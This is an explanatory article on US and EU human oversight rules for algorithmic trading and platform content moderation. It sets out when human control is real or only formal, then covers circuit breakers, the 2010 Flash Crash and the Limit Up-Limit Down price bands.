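# Human oversight rules for algorithmic trading and content moderation, and whether they kept people in control

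## How trading and content moderation were automated, and which rules followed

Human oversight rules are laws that keep people responsible for what an automated system does and usually give them a way to limit, check or stop it. Financial markets and online platforms came under such rules early because computers were already making a large share of their routine decisions. In algorithmic trading, a computer sets at least one feature of an order to buy or sell, such as its timing, price or size. In content moderation, a platform such as Facebook or TikTok decides whether a user's post may stay up, and software makes many of those decisions before any person has seen the post. The main rules come from the United States and the European Union and apply at particular points in the two processes, such as just before an order leaves a broker or after a platform has removed a post.

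### From a client's order to the exchange

People used to trade shares face to face on an exchange floor, or by telephone with a dealer. The legal scholars Rauterberg and Mahoney describe how automated matching of buy and sell orders has mostly replaced both. Trading in a listed share, once concentrated on the exchange that listed it, is now spread across many electronic venues.

A large order usually starts with a portfolio manager, who runs a fund. *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) traces its path from there. The manager enters the order into an order management system, where it must pass legal and in-house checks and the firm may combine it with other managers' orders for the same share. It then moves to an execution management system, which connects the firm's trading desk to its brokers. The desk assigns the order to one of a broker's algorithms and sets a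 few boundaries: how many shares to trade, when to start and finish, the worst acceptable price, and the largest fraction of market volume the order may take up. The broker's software cuts this "parent order" into smaller "child orders" and sends them to exchanges and other venues, one after another or several at a time. Reports of completed trades travel back along the same route, and the order management system divides the shares among the funds.

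Once the broker has the parent order, the process is mostly automatic. For each child order, the software sets the price, how long the order stays open, whether other traders can see it, and where it goes. The desk can watch this on a screen, but there are many orders to follow. Beason and Wahal studied four standard algorithms from one large broker, which 961 institutions used between 2012 and 2016. About 2.3 million parent orders produced more than 300 million child orders, or about 130 each. The average parent order was for $287,000 worth of shares over 84 minutes, or roughly one child order every 40 seconds. A busy desk has many parent orders open at the same time.

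Algorithms split large orders into smaller child orders because a large order moves the price against the person who places it. Even child orders move prices somewhat. In Beason and Wahal's data, a child order priced to trade at once moved quoted prices by about two basis points (hundredths of a percent) within ten seconds, and one that waited in the queue moved them by 0.84. The algorithms therefore alternate between waiting for a better price and paying for speed, and many child orders never trade. When the share of aggressively priced child orders was one standard deviation higher, the client's expected trading costs were 10 to 23 percent higher.

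Brokers' staff once executed trades by hand. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) attributes the spread of execution algorithms in currency markets to electronic trading, growing computing power and the scattering of trades across many venues. The same pressures exist in share markets, where prices on several venues can change within milliseconds.

Execution algorithms carry out a decision that a person has already made. Firms that trade with their own money also use algorithms to decide whether to trade, and EU law covers both uses. The European Union's *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014), known as MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders "with limited or no human intervention". The definition excludes software that only picks the venue. It still applies when traders approve each order before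 it goes out, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national market supervisors. ESMA's reason is that a computer still set the order's parameters. ESMA adds that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

An investor normally needs a broker to send orders to an exchange, and the orders arrive under the broker's identification code. Some brokers let clients use that code directly. Under direct market access, the client's orders still pass through the broker's systems. Under sponsored access, they bypass those systems, and before 2011 some brokers applied no checks to such orders, a practice traders called "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for all of these trades, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2010), pointed out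 that the broker could be unaware of them and have no mechanism to control them.

In an example from the SEC, a malfunctioning algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm takes two minutes to notice, the algorithm has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Regulators did not conclude that algorithmic trading should end. A decade later, the SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that it had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some studies showed that certain types made periods of stress worse.

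### From a post to a restriction

A platform learns of doubtful posts through its own searches, mostly run by software, or through notices from users and "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise in illegal content. Most of the largest social networks find nearly all such posts through their own searches. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted about 184 million decisions Facebook took on its own initiative in the second half of 2025, against about 186,000 that began with an ordinary notice of illegal content. The usual ground was a breach of the platform's own terms, whether or not the post also broke the law.

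The next step is to judge the post. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses two pieces of software for this, according to its *How enforcement technology works* (2022). One model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech. A separate enforcement system uses the prediction to determine whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human review team.

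Software therefore selects which posts reviewers see. Meta writes that under an earlier approach, reviewers often spent too much time on minor or plainly harmless posts, so the company now ranks posts and puts the potentially most harmful first. A user's report does not guarantee that a person will look at the post. If the software can analyse the reported post, it acts on it or leaves it alone without a reviewer.

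For years, Facebook let automated systems act before human reviewers on only a few kinds of content, such as spam. In *How We Review Content* (2020), the company announced that these systems would act first on more content across all types of violation, and would remove posts when a breach was extremely likely. In March 2026, according to ChatAI's *Meta Expands AI Content Moderation, Cuts Reliance on Human Reviewers* (2026), Meta began to deploy more advanced AI systems and rely less on outside moderation firms, while people kept the more complex and high-risk decisions. Meta said in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that it also plans to strengthen its own specialised team.

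Platforms automated content moderation mainly because of volume. Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million recorded decisions by the eight largest social platforms in the EU for the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. At one minute each, those decisions would fill about 7,000 eight-hour shifts a day. The count includes only restrictions, not posts that a platform examined and left up.

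It is hard to establish how many of these decisions a person saw. The public record is the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, to which online platforms must report each restriction. In September 2026 it showed 3.8 billion decisions from 367 active platforms over the previous 180 days, 43 percent of them fully automated. That percentage is not a reliable measure of automation on social media, because marketplaces dominate the total. Maynard notes on a personal site that repackages the data, also called *DSA Transparency Database*, that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. Among the social networks, Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok labelled most of its decisions as fully automated and X almost none. X nevertheless made its decisions almost instantly, which is hard to reconcile with manual work. Facebook and Instagram described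 extensive automated moderation in their periodic reports but marked no database entries as fully automated.

After restricting a post, the platform must tell the user why in a statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions should contain, the statement must include the restriction, the facts behind it, the legal or contractual ground, whether the platform used automated means, and how the user can seek redress.

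### The rules in order of date

On 6 May 2010, US financial markets fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and recovered shortly afterwards, in what became known as the Flash Crash.

The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. It had proposed the rule that January, before the crash strengthened the case for it. As an agency rule, it is binding law, which the SEC made under powers Congress gave it in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule requires brokers and dealers with direct access to a trading venue, including those that lend their access to clients, to control the risks of the orders they send. By banning unchecked orders, it ended naked access. Most of its duties applied from July 2011, and the SEC enforces it.

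On 1 August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, a large US broker, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The SEC fined Knight $12 million (SEC, 2013) in its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

The EU passed MiFID II in May 2014. It is a directive, so it binds trading firms only through the national laws that member states must pass to implement it. Article 17 covers investment firms that trade by algorithm and some members of trading venues that need no licence as investment firms. The practical detail is in a technical standard, RTS 6, which ESMA drafted and the Commission adopted as a regulation that applies to firms directly. RTS 6 is officially *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) and has applied since 3 January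 2018. National financial supervisors enforce both texts, and ESMA works to keep their practice consistent. In a briefing it describes as non-binding, ESMA (2026) states that a firm that buys its algorithm from someone else remains fully and solely responsible for complying.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU regulation that applies in every member state without national legislation, followed in 2022. It covers online intermediaries, placing more duties on online platforms than on other hosting services, and the most on "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The largest had to comply from 2023 and all the others from 17 February 2024, a date that the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* gives for the general reporting duties. Users gained a right to challenge a platform's moderation decisions. National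 authorities called Digital Services Coordinators supervise most platforms, and the Commission leads supervision of the very large ones. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

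The EU's AI Act, also a regulation, entered into force in August 2024. It binds the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them. Its strictest duties, including human oversight, apply to systems it lists as high-risk. National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, while the Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models. The law firm Linklaters notes in *ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* that AI-based algorithmic trading is not a high-risk use, so trading firms' human oversight duties still come mainly from MiFID II and RTS 6.

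Most of these duties fall on companies, which can act only through people, such as a trader watching a screen or a reviewer handling complaints. Did the rules leave these people able to decide what the machines do, or did they only name someone as responsible for it?

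## What counts as human control, and when it is only formal

Human authority is people's actual power to decide, change or stop what an automated system does. Formal control is a human role that exists in rules, job titles or signatures but does not change outcomes, although it can look identical to human authority from the outside.

Polish employment offices, for example, used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Advisers supervised the system and had the authority to override it. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), the advisers had excessive workloads, insufficient training and no clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from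 higher authorities. Where managers prohibited overrides, the advisers' control was only formal, because they had to accept the algorithm's category.

### Five conditions of control

A person controls an automated decision if five conditions hold. They have information about what the system is doing and why. They have time to consider that information before the decision takes effect or becomes hard to undo. They have the power to change or stop the decision, and the competence to judge when they should. Their interventions sometimes change the outcome. This is a working test for comparing rules, and no statute contains it in this form.

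The first four conditions closely follow an argument about blame in *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law places people in automated decisions. The study accepts that someone may legitimately bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The fifth condition is necessary because a person can have all four and still approve everything the system proposes.

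Effect is the hardest condition to measure. If reviewers overturn nothing, they may be approving everything without proper review, or the system may be making few mistakes. Frequent overrides are not reassuring either. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats a frequent need for intervention as evidence that the system is not ready for use. Two measures in the checklist, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, can help. An organisation can test how its operators decide without the system's support, and it can plant false results and record how accurately and quickly operators respond. A reviewer who overturns only one real decision in a thousand probably still has authority if they catch nearly every planted error, but probably does not if they miss them.

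EU law covers the five conditions unevenly, with competence appearing most often. Under RTS 6, as ESMA explains, a trading firm's compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how its algorithms operate. They must also stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical detail, which partly meets the information condition. Article 20 of the DSA requires "appropriately qualified staff" to supervise decisions on complaints. Under Article 26(2) of the AI Act, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

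The trading and platform rules also provide for the power to override an algorithm, but they mainly require the company to have it. RTS 6 requires kill functionality, which can cancel all of a firm's unexecuted orders at once. Article 20 requires a platform to reverse a restriction if a complaint shows that neither the law nor the platform's own policies justify it. Both largely let the company choose which employees hold that power.

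These three laws are weakest on time, because none sets a minimum period for a human check. Article 20 requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely manner, but this protects the user from a long wait and may leave the reviewer with less time. Lawmakers can regulate time. Crootof and colleagues cite US rules for systems that stop a train automatically, which require the designer to ensure that the train's operator has adequate warning before having to act and receives timely feedback on what the automation is doing and why. The EDPS checklist, which is not binding, includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and a formal "stop-the-line" authority that lets an operator halt the whole system without risk of reprisal.

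### Three holders of authority

Authority over an automated decision can rest with the firm's staff, the person it affects, or a public body. A rule can strengthen one party's authority without changing the others'.

Article 20 of the DSA gives a user whose post Facebook has removed the right to make the company reconsider, free of charge. The value of that right may depend on the moderators who review the decision. But Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), point out that the DSA contains virtually no regulation of moderators' pay, working conditions, qualifications or training.

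RTS 6 mainly strengthens the firm's control functions and public supervisors. Each year a trading firm must assess and validate its algorithms, and senior management must approve the result. ESMA expects national supervisors to verify this self-assessment. It also wants each trading strategy to be distinguishable, so that supervisors can trace disorderly trading to the strategy behind it. Supervisors therefore learn more about the firm, but they usually act after the trades. RTS 6 gives an investor on the other side of a mistaken trade no right to make the firm reconsider it.

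The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. According to *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a decision falls into this category when there is no meaningful human intervention. The protection of the person affected therefore depends on the authority of the employee who intervenes. If that employee merely signs, the person loses the protection, though the paperwork looks the same.

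Authority is divided even within a firm. ESMA expects the trading, risk management and compliance functions to set order limits together, and traders may not override the strictest limits on their own. Those limits shift authority from the trader to the colleagues who set them.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

People often describe human control by the person's position relative to the system. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written in 2019 by an expert group the Commission had set up, distinguishes three approaches. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group said is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable", a reservation reproduced on the web page *Human Agency and Oversight*. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation.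 Human-in-command means that people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

In trading, someone who approves each order is in the loop. A desk that sets an algorithm's limits and watches its child orders on a screen is on the loop, and the executives who decide whether to run the algorithm are in command. In content moderation, a reviewer is in the loop for posts that the software sends for review. Nobody is in the loop when the software deletes a post by itself, although engineers and policy staff may be on the loop.

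Writers use the terms for human oversight differently. Crootof and colleagues use "human in the loop" for an individual who takes part in one particular algorithmic decision, and some writers use "on the loop" only for live supervision, excluding the design stage. The larger problem is that these terms describe a person's position in the process, which does not guarantee time or competence. A reviewer in the loop who has three seconds for each post may have less authority than an executive who never sees a post but can withdraw the software.

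### Why involve a person at all

Crootof and colleagues say policymakers who require a human role rarely specify its purpose. They identify nine possible purposes, several of which may apply to the same person, and argue that the purpose determines which abilities the person must have. Someone who is there to correct errors must be able to change the system's result. Someone who is there to justify a decision needs insight into it but not the power to change it, and someone who is there only to absorb blame may only need to be present.

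| Reason | What the person is there to do | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Catch errors, adjust results to unusual circumstances, counter bias | Ability to change the result |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A working means of stopping it, and time to use it |
| Justification | Give reasons for the decision | Insight into how the system reached it |
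| Dignity | Show respect for the person affected | Disputed: some think human involvement is enough in itself |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Power, information, judgment and time, if the blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that someone has done something about the risks | Presence |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Human speed |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | Presence |
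| Interface | Link the system to its users | Ability to pass on and explain information |

The same role can serve one of these reasons and fail another. Griffin and Stallman, writing on Verfassungsblog, applied an earlier, six-reason version of the list to complaints under Article 20 of the DSA. They considered preserving jobs a very bad reason because moderators' working conditions are so poor. They also doubted that having a badly paid worker on the other side of the world glance at a post serves the user's dignity. They thought accountability added little, since the DSA already regulates platforms' liability. The remaining reasons were improving accuracy, providing justification and making decisions comprehensible to users. A reviewer who can write a clear explanation but cannot restore the post serves the last two but does not improve accuracy.

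Griffin and Stallman do not reject the dignity argument completely. They object mainly to cursory human review, and they propose that someone who loses all access to a platform should generally be able to appeal to a human representative and communicate properly with that person.

### Automation bias, rubber-stamping and the moral crumple zone

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes it as an old phenomenon, well documented in aviation, with technical, psychological, social and normative causes that can interact. Experiments have found it even among experienced radiologists, and the AI Act mentions it by name.

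Rubber-stamping means approving results without examining them. Automation bias is one cause, but people also rubber-stamp results they do not trust. The EDPS notes that operators may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Griffin and Stallman also expect that giving moderators more cases would lead to more rubber-stamping. The remedy depends on the cause, so training may help a reviewer who trusts the software too much but will do little for one whose manager treats every override as a mistake.

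According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect equivalent to an automated one. The law may still treat the decision as human, so an operator's signature can satisfy an oversight rule even when the software in effect determines the outcome.

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The researcher Madeleine Elish named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the human operator of an automated system protects the technology. Crootof and colleagues add that the operator shields the people who designed, programmed, bought or deployed the system, some of whom may have been better able to prevent the accident. They report that US judges regularly hold the human in the loop liable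 for accidents involving robots.

A person with only formal control becomes a moral crumple zone only if they are also blamed. In algorithmic trading, the rules place responsibility mainly on the firm, which seems fair because the firm chose to run the algorithm and can normally stop it. The case is harder when the software comes from an outside supplier. ESMA concedes that the firm may then lack direct control over the system and may be unable to ensure by itself that all the requirements are met, but still holds the firm responsible. Under ESMA's contractual solution, the supplier can commit to compliance where the firm cannot achieve it alone, and the firm should keep an unconditional ability to monitor, suspend or terminate the trading without the supplier's consent. A firm without that ability would itself be close to a moral crumple zone.

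### A trader who must authorise every order

Some firms require a trader to authorise orders, singly or in batches, before the computer sends them to an exchange. Under ESMA's February 2026 briefing, this is still algorithmic trading, because human intervention takes trading outside the definition only if people determine every feature of the order. Using a program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count as algorithmic trading, as long as no algorithm then executes the trade.

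ESMA's point is about classification and does not imply that the trader is powerless. A trader who studies a computer-built order and rejects it exercises more judgment than one who types in whatever an alert suggested, although only the first is covered by the algorithmic trading rules. Still, it would take a good deal for the authorising trader to meet the five conditions.

The trader would need more information than the order on the screen. Suppose a client wants to buy 10,000 shares and an employee enters 1,000,000. The algorithm splits this parent order into child orders of a few hundred shares, each of which looks normal. ESMA warns that size limits on child orders alone cannot prevent such an error and expects firms to check the parent order as well. A trader who approves child orders one at a time would miss the error too, unless the screen shows the total.

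A trader may also have too little time to review each order. In Beason and Wahal's data, a parent order produced one child order every 40 seconds on average. At that rate, a trader with 20 parent orders open would have two seconds for each approval, which is enough to press a button. Approving orders in batches would allow more time per click, but the trader might then have to accept or reject sound and faulty orders together.

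The trader would also need the power to refuse an order, or change its price or size, without needing a superior's permission or being penalised for the missed trade. Competence would mean knowing the algorithm well enough to recognise an odd proposal, which is harder if the algorithm uses AI. ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, but the trader needs that explanation before the order goes out, not the next day, when a compliance officer might read it. To show that the trader's control has an effect, the firm's records would have to contain some refusals or changes, or at least evidence that its traders catch planted errors.

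A trader who approves every order in two seconds fails most tests of human control. The role may still serve a purpose, since Crootof and colleagues mention human approval of individual trades as a way to reduce the risks or the competitive advantage of high-frequency trading. Approval delays the trade even if the trader doesn't read the order, so it can slow trading without correcting errors. The trading desk probably has more authority earlier, when it sets the algorithm's limits.

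### Control is different from safety

The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. That definition combines whether people have authority with whether they use it well. Under the five conditions, a person who overrides a correct result has still exercised authority.

Human involvement did not prevent poor results at Michigan's unemployment agency. The agency's automated system accused people of benefit fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that 93 percent of the findings made without human involvement were wrong, as were 44 percent of those in which a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure exactly what the reviewers contributed. But even if they prevented many errors, the process remained unsafe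 for the people it accused.

Crootof and colleagues warn against assuming that a person will make up for whatever a machine does badly. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Adding a person changes how the whole system behaves and can introduce new errors. A regulator may still want a person there for the sake of dignity or accountability, and accept some loss of speed or accuracy in return.

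An orderly financial market is poor evidence that people control it. A computer can keep trading orderly by blocking an order that exceeds a price limit, without anyone making a decision at that moment. Circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast, may also calm a market without anyone choosing to stop it, though the pause gives people time to decide what to do next. Human control doesn't guarantee order either. ESMA expects even firms that do no algorithmic trading to have checks against "fat finger" mistakes, or typing errors, because an erroneous order can disrupt the market whoever entered it.

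## Automatic trading halts and the Flash Crash of 2010

Circuit breakers give people time to think by stopping both people and machines from trading. An exchange's software imposes the halt when the price crosses a threshold that people set beforehand, so nobody has to notice the trouble first. On 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, a US futures exchange had such a mechanism, but the share exchanges had no common rule for pausing trading in a single stock.

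### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, spent nearly five months reconstructing that day. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a post on the blog Can Turtles Fly, reproduces the executive summary of their final report.

Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled the markets. By 2:30 pm the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5 percent. Waiting orders to buy E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, had also shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The staff did not name the company, but press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day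 caused flash crash, say regulators*.

For an earlier sale of similar size, the same company had combined manual orders with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time it used one algorithm, set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume regardless of price or time, and sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes. Barclays Capital supplied the algorithm, but the seller chose the settings, according to a New York Times account quoted on Can Turtles Fly.

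The volume target made the algorithm sell faster when other traders traded more. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would aim to sell about 1,800 in the next. High-frequency trading firms, which use computers to trade rapidly and seldom hold much for long, probably bought the first contracts and soon began to resell them. Their reselling added to volume, so the algorithm sold faster even though few buyers had appeared who would keep the contracts.

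The E-Mini price fell about 3 percent in the four minutes from 2:41. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, passing the same positions back and forth, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Unfilled buy orders dropped to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7 percent.

At 2:45:28 software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-Mini market, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains the mechanism. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. If the latest trade would trigger enough of these orders to push the price outside a fixed range, the software pauses trading before those sales begin. For the E-Mini the range was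 six points either way, or about 0.6 percent at that day's prices. The mechanism had paused E-Mini trading several times during the financial crisis in the autumn of 2008.

When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and then began to rise. The sell algorithm kept running until about 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, less than half of its total, and sold the rest mostly while prices were recovering. The five-second pause did not make anyone at the fund company reconsider the order.

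The timing suggests that the pause helped, although a single episode cannot establish that prices would have kept falling without it. Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, found few convincing explanations in the staff's account of the cause and criticized in particular its key finding about the large sell order.

### What people did during and after the crash

The futures price was already recovering when many individual shares fell furthest. At about 2:45, many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had their automated systems pause because prices had crossed limits the firms had set. Traders and risk managers then had to decide whether to resume, considering whether the prices were real or came from faulty data, how much their firm could lose, and whether its systems could handle the volume. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard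 about.

Many firms decided to stay out of the market. Others offered to trade fewer shares or at worse prices, and some went back to manual trading, but they could follow only a fraction of their usual securities because volume had risen nearly tenfold. The people at these firms had the power to act, and their decisions made the outcome worse. Staying out was reasonable for each firm, but because so many did it, the market didn't have enough buyers.

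Orders to sell at any available price were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers post to satisfy a duty to quote, without expecting anyone to trade at them. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. But more than 98 percent of the roughly 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10 percent of their 2:40 price.

After the market closed, the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, agreed to cancel all trades made at 60 percent or more away from the 2:40 price. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, and many of those trades came from small investors' orders. A sale at 55 percent below the 2:40 price was not cancelled.

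The cancellations corrected the worst results, but firms had also stayed out of the market partly because their trades might be cancelled. A firm that bought a falling share and sold a related security to limit its risk could have one trade cancelled and be left with the other. By September the SEC (2010) had approved clearer rules on which trades exchanges would cancel.

### From single-stock pauses to price bands

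The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) already slowed trading in a share after a sharp price move, but this could not stop the price from falling on other exchanges. On 6 May the slowdown may have made matters worse, because orders could go to exchanges that were still trading normally. The CFTC and SEC also recorded the opposite view, that the slowdown attracted buyers and absorbed some of the selling.

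Within five weeks of the crash, the SEC (2010) had approved a rule requiring every US exchange to pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent or more within five minutes. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said in a statement quoted by HousingWire that a simultaneous pause would "provide time for buyers and sellers to trade at rational prices". The rule at first covered shares in the S&P 500, and from September also those in the Russell 1000 index of large companies and some exchange-traded funds.

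This circuit breaker reacted to a price the market had already reached, so the trade that triggered it could itself be a bad one. Its replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, prevents trades outside a moving price band. The SEC approved it as a pilot in May 2012, the exchanges began using it in April 2013, and it became permanent in April 2019.

The LULD Plan sorts securities into two tiers. Tier 1 contains the S&P 500, the Russell 1000 and selected exchange-traded products, and Tier 2 contains nearly everything else. The width of the band depends on the tier and on the previous day's closing price.

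| Previous closing price | Band above and below the reference price |
|---|---|
| Above $3, Tier 1 | 5 percent |
| Above $3, Tier 2 | 10 percent |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20 percent |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75 percent, whichever is less |

The bands double for the last 25 minutes of the day, except for Tier 2 shares above $3. The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. A Tier 1 share with a reference price of $25 may trade within 5% of it, between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest asking price falls to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state", in which trading can continue at that price. The limit state ends if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the offers at $23.75 or sellers withdraw them. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five minutes.

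If the average price over five minutes then falls to $24, the band moves to between $22.80 and $25.20, so a share can fall a long way in a day if it falls gradually. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) acknowledged a trade-off in setting the band's width. Wide bands allow trades at prices far from a share's value, while narrow ones cause pauses that can keep the price from adjusting to real news.

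### How halts performed later

On 24 August 2015 US shares opened sharply lower. Within 15 minutes, more than 20 percent of S&P 500 companies had fallen at least 10 percent below their previous close, according to an SEC research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The price bands triggered 1,278 halts that day. Of these, 1,058 occurred in 327 exchange-traded products, as InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported. About 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no halts.

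Most exchange-traded products are funds that hold a basket of other securities, so traders judge a fund's value from the prices of its holdings. That morning, the NYSE's own safeguards delayed the start of trading in nearly half of those holdings, so traders had to value the funds without many of the prices they needed.

Eric Noll, who ran the brokerage firm Convergex, told an SEC advisory committee that halts did not provide the stability they should. He said market makers often skipped the auctions that restarted trading, which perpetuated the cycle of halts, according to *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting* by SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry. In a letter to the SEC, SIFMA was more favourable and credited the bands with limiting panic selling that day.

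The exchanges changed the procedure in November 2017. Other venues must now wait to resume trading until the listing exchange has held a reopening auction, which brings buyers and sellers together in one place. If the auction does not produce a price within its permitted range, the exchange extends the auction and gradually widens the range.

Evidence from more ordinary days is mostly favourable. The SEC cited an analysis by its economists that found less extreme short-lived volatility under the bands than under the 2010 circuit breakers, although the result depended on the method. More than 90 percent of limit states ended within five seconds. Another analysis found more pauses and cancelled trades in Tier 2 securities than under the earlier system. The SEC suggested that this might be due to faulty reference prices, which the exchanges later fixed.

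US exchanges also halt the entire share market if the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close. The SEC lowered the thresholds for these halts when it approved the price bands, as Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC Approves New Circuit Breakers to Control Market Volatility* reported. A fall of 7 or 13 percent now stops trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day. A fall of 20 percent closes the market until the next day.

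In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the 7 percent halt took effect on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Trading resumed each time and the fall never reached the next threshold of 13 percent, though the S&P 500 closed 12 percent down on 16 March. The pandemic was a real reason for shares to lose value, so a 15-minute pause could only give investors time to absorb the news. In April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, the index lost about 6 percent in one day, just short of the 7 percent threshold.

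Halts in single securities are routine by comparison. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counted 10,763 pauses in 2025, or about 43 per trading day, up from 8,787 in 2024. About 11 percent of limit states led to a pause. Ordinary Tier 2 shares priced at $3 or more accounted for about 65 percent of the pauses but 41 percent of the securities. The committee saw no need to adjust the price bands. Its figures measure how often trading paused, but not whether prices were more accurate when it resumed.

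The mechanism can fail. On 3 June 2024, a technical fault in the published price bands halted trading in about 40 stocks on the NYSE. Shares in Berkshire Hathaway, worth more than $600,000 each, briefly appeared to have lost over 99 percent of their value. The exchange cancelled the erroneous trades.

### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it locks them in, making the price more likely to reach the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), and Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reached a similar result with a different model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024).

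In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall in the main index and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. On 4 January, the rule's first day, and again on 7 January, the index fell 5 percent, trading paused, and the fall reached 7 percent soon after trading resumed. The regulator then suspended the rule. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first pause had good reason to do so quickly, before the market closed. But bad economic news was also driving prices down, so the rule's effect is hard to isolate.

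The US price bands may create a weaker incentive, since they usually stop trading in one share for a few minutes rather than in the whole market for a day. If reaching a band set off a rush to sell, limit states should often turn into pauses, but about nine in ten do not. This is only indirect evidence, because a rush could happen before the price reaches the band.

Hautsch and Horvath tested the pauses introduced after 2010 in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), using order data from the Nasdaq exchange. They found that traders behaved differently when they expected a pause. The pauses interrupted price trends and helped the market find a new price, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices both increased afterwards.

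### Halts in the European Union

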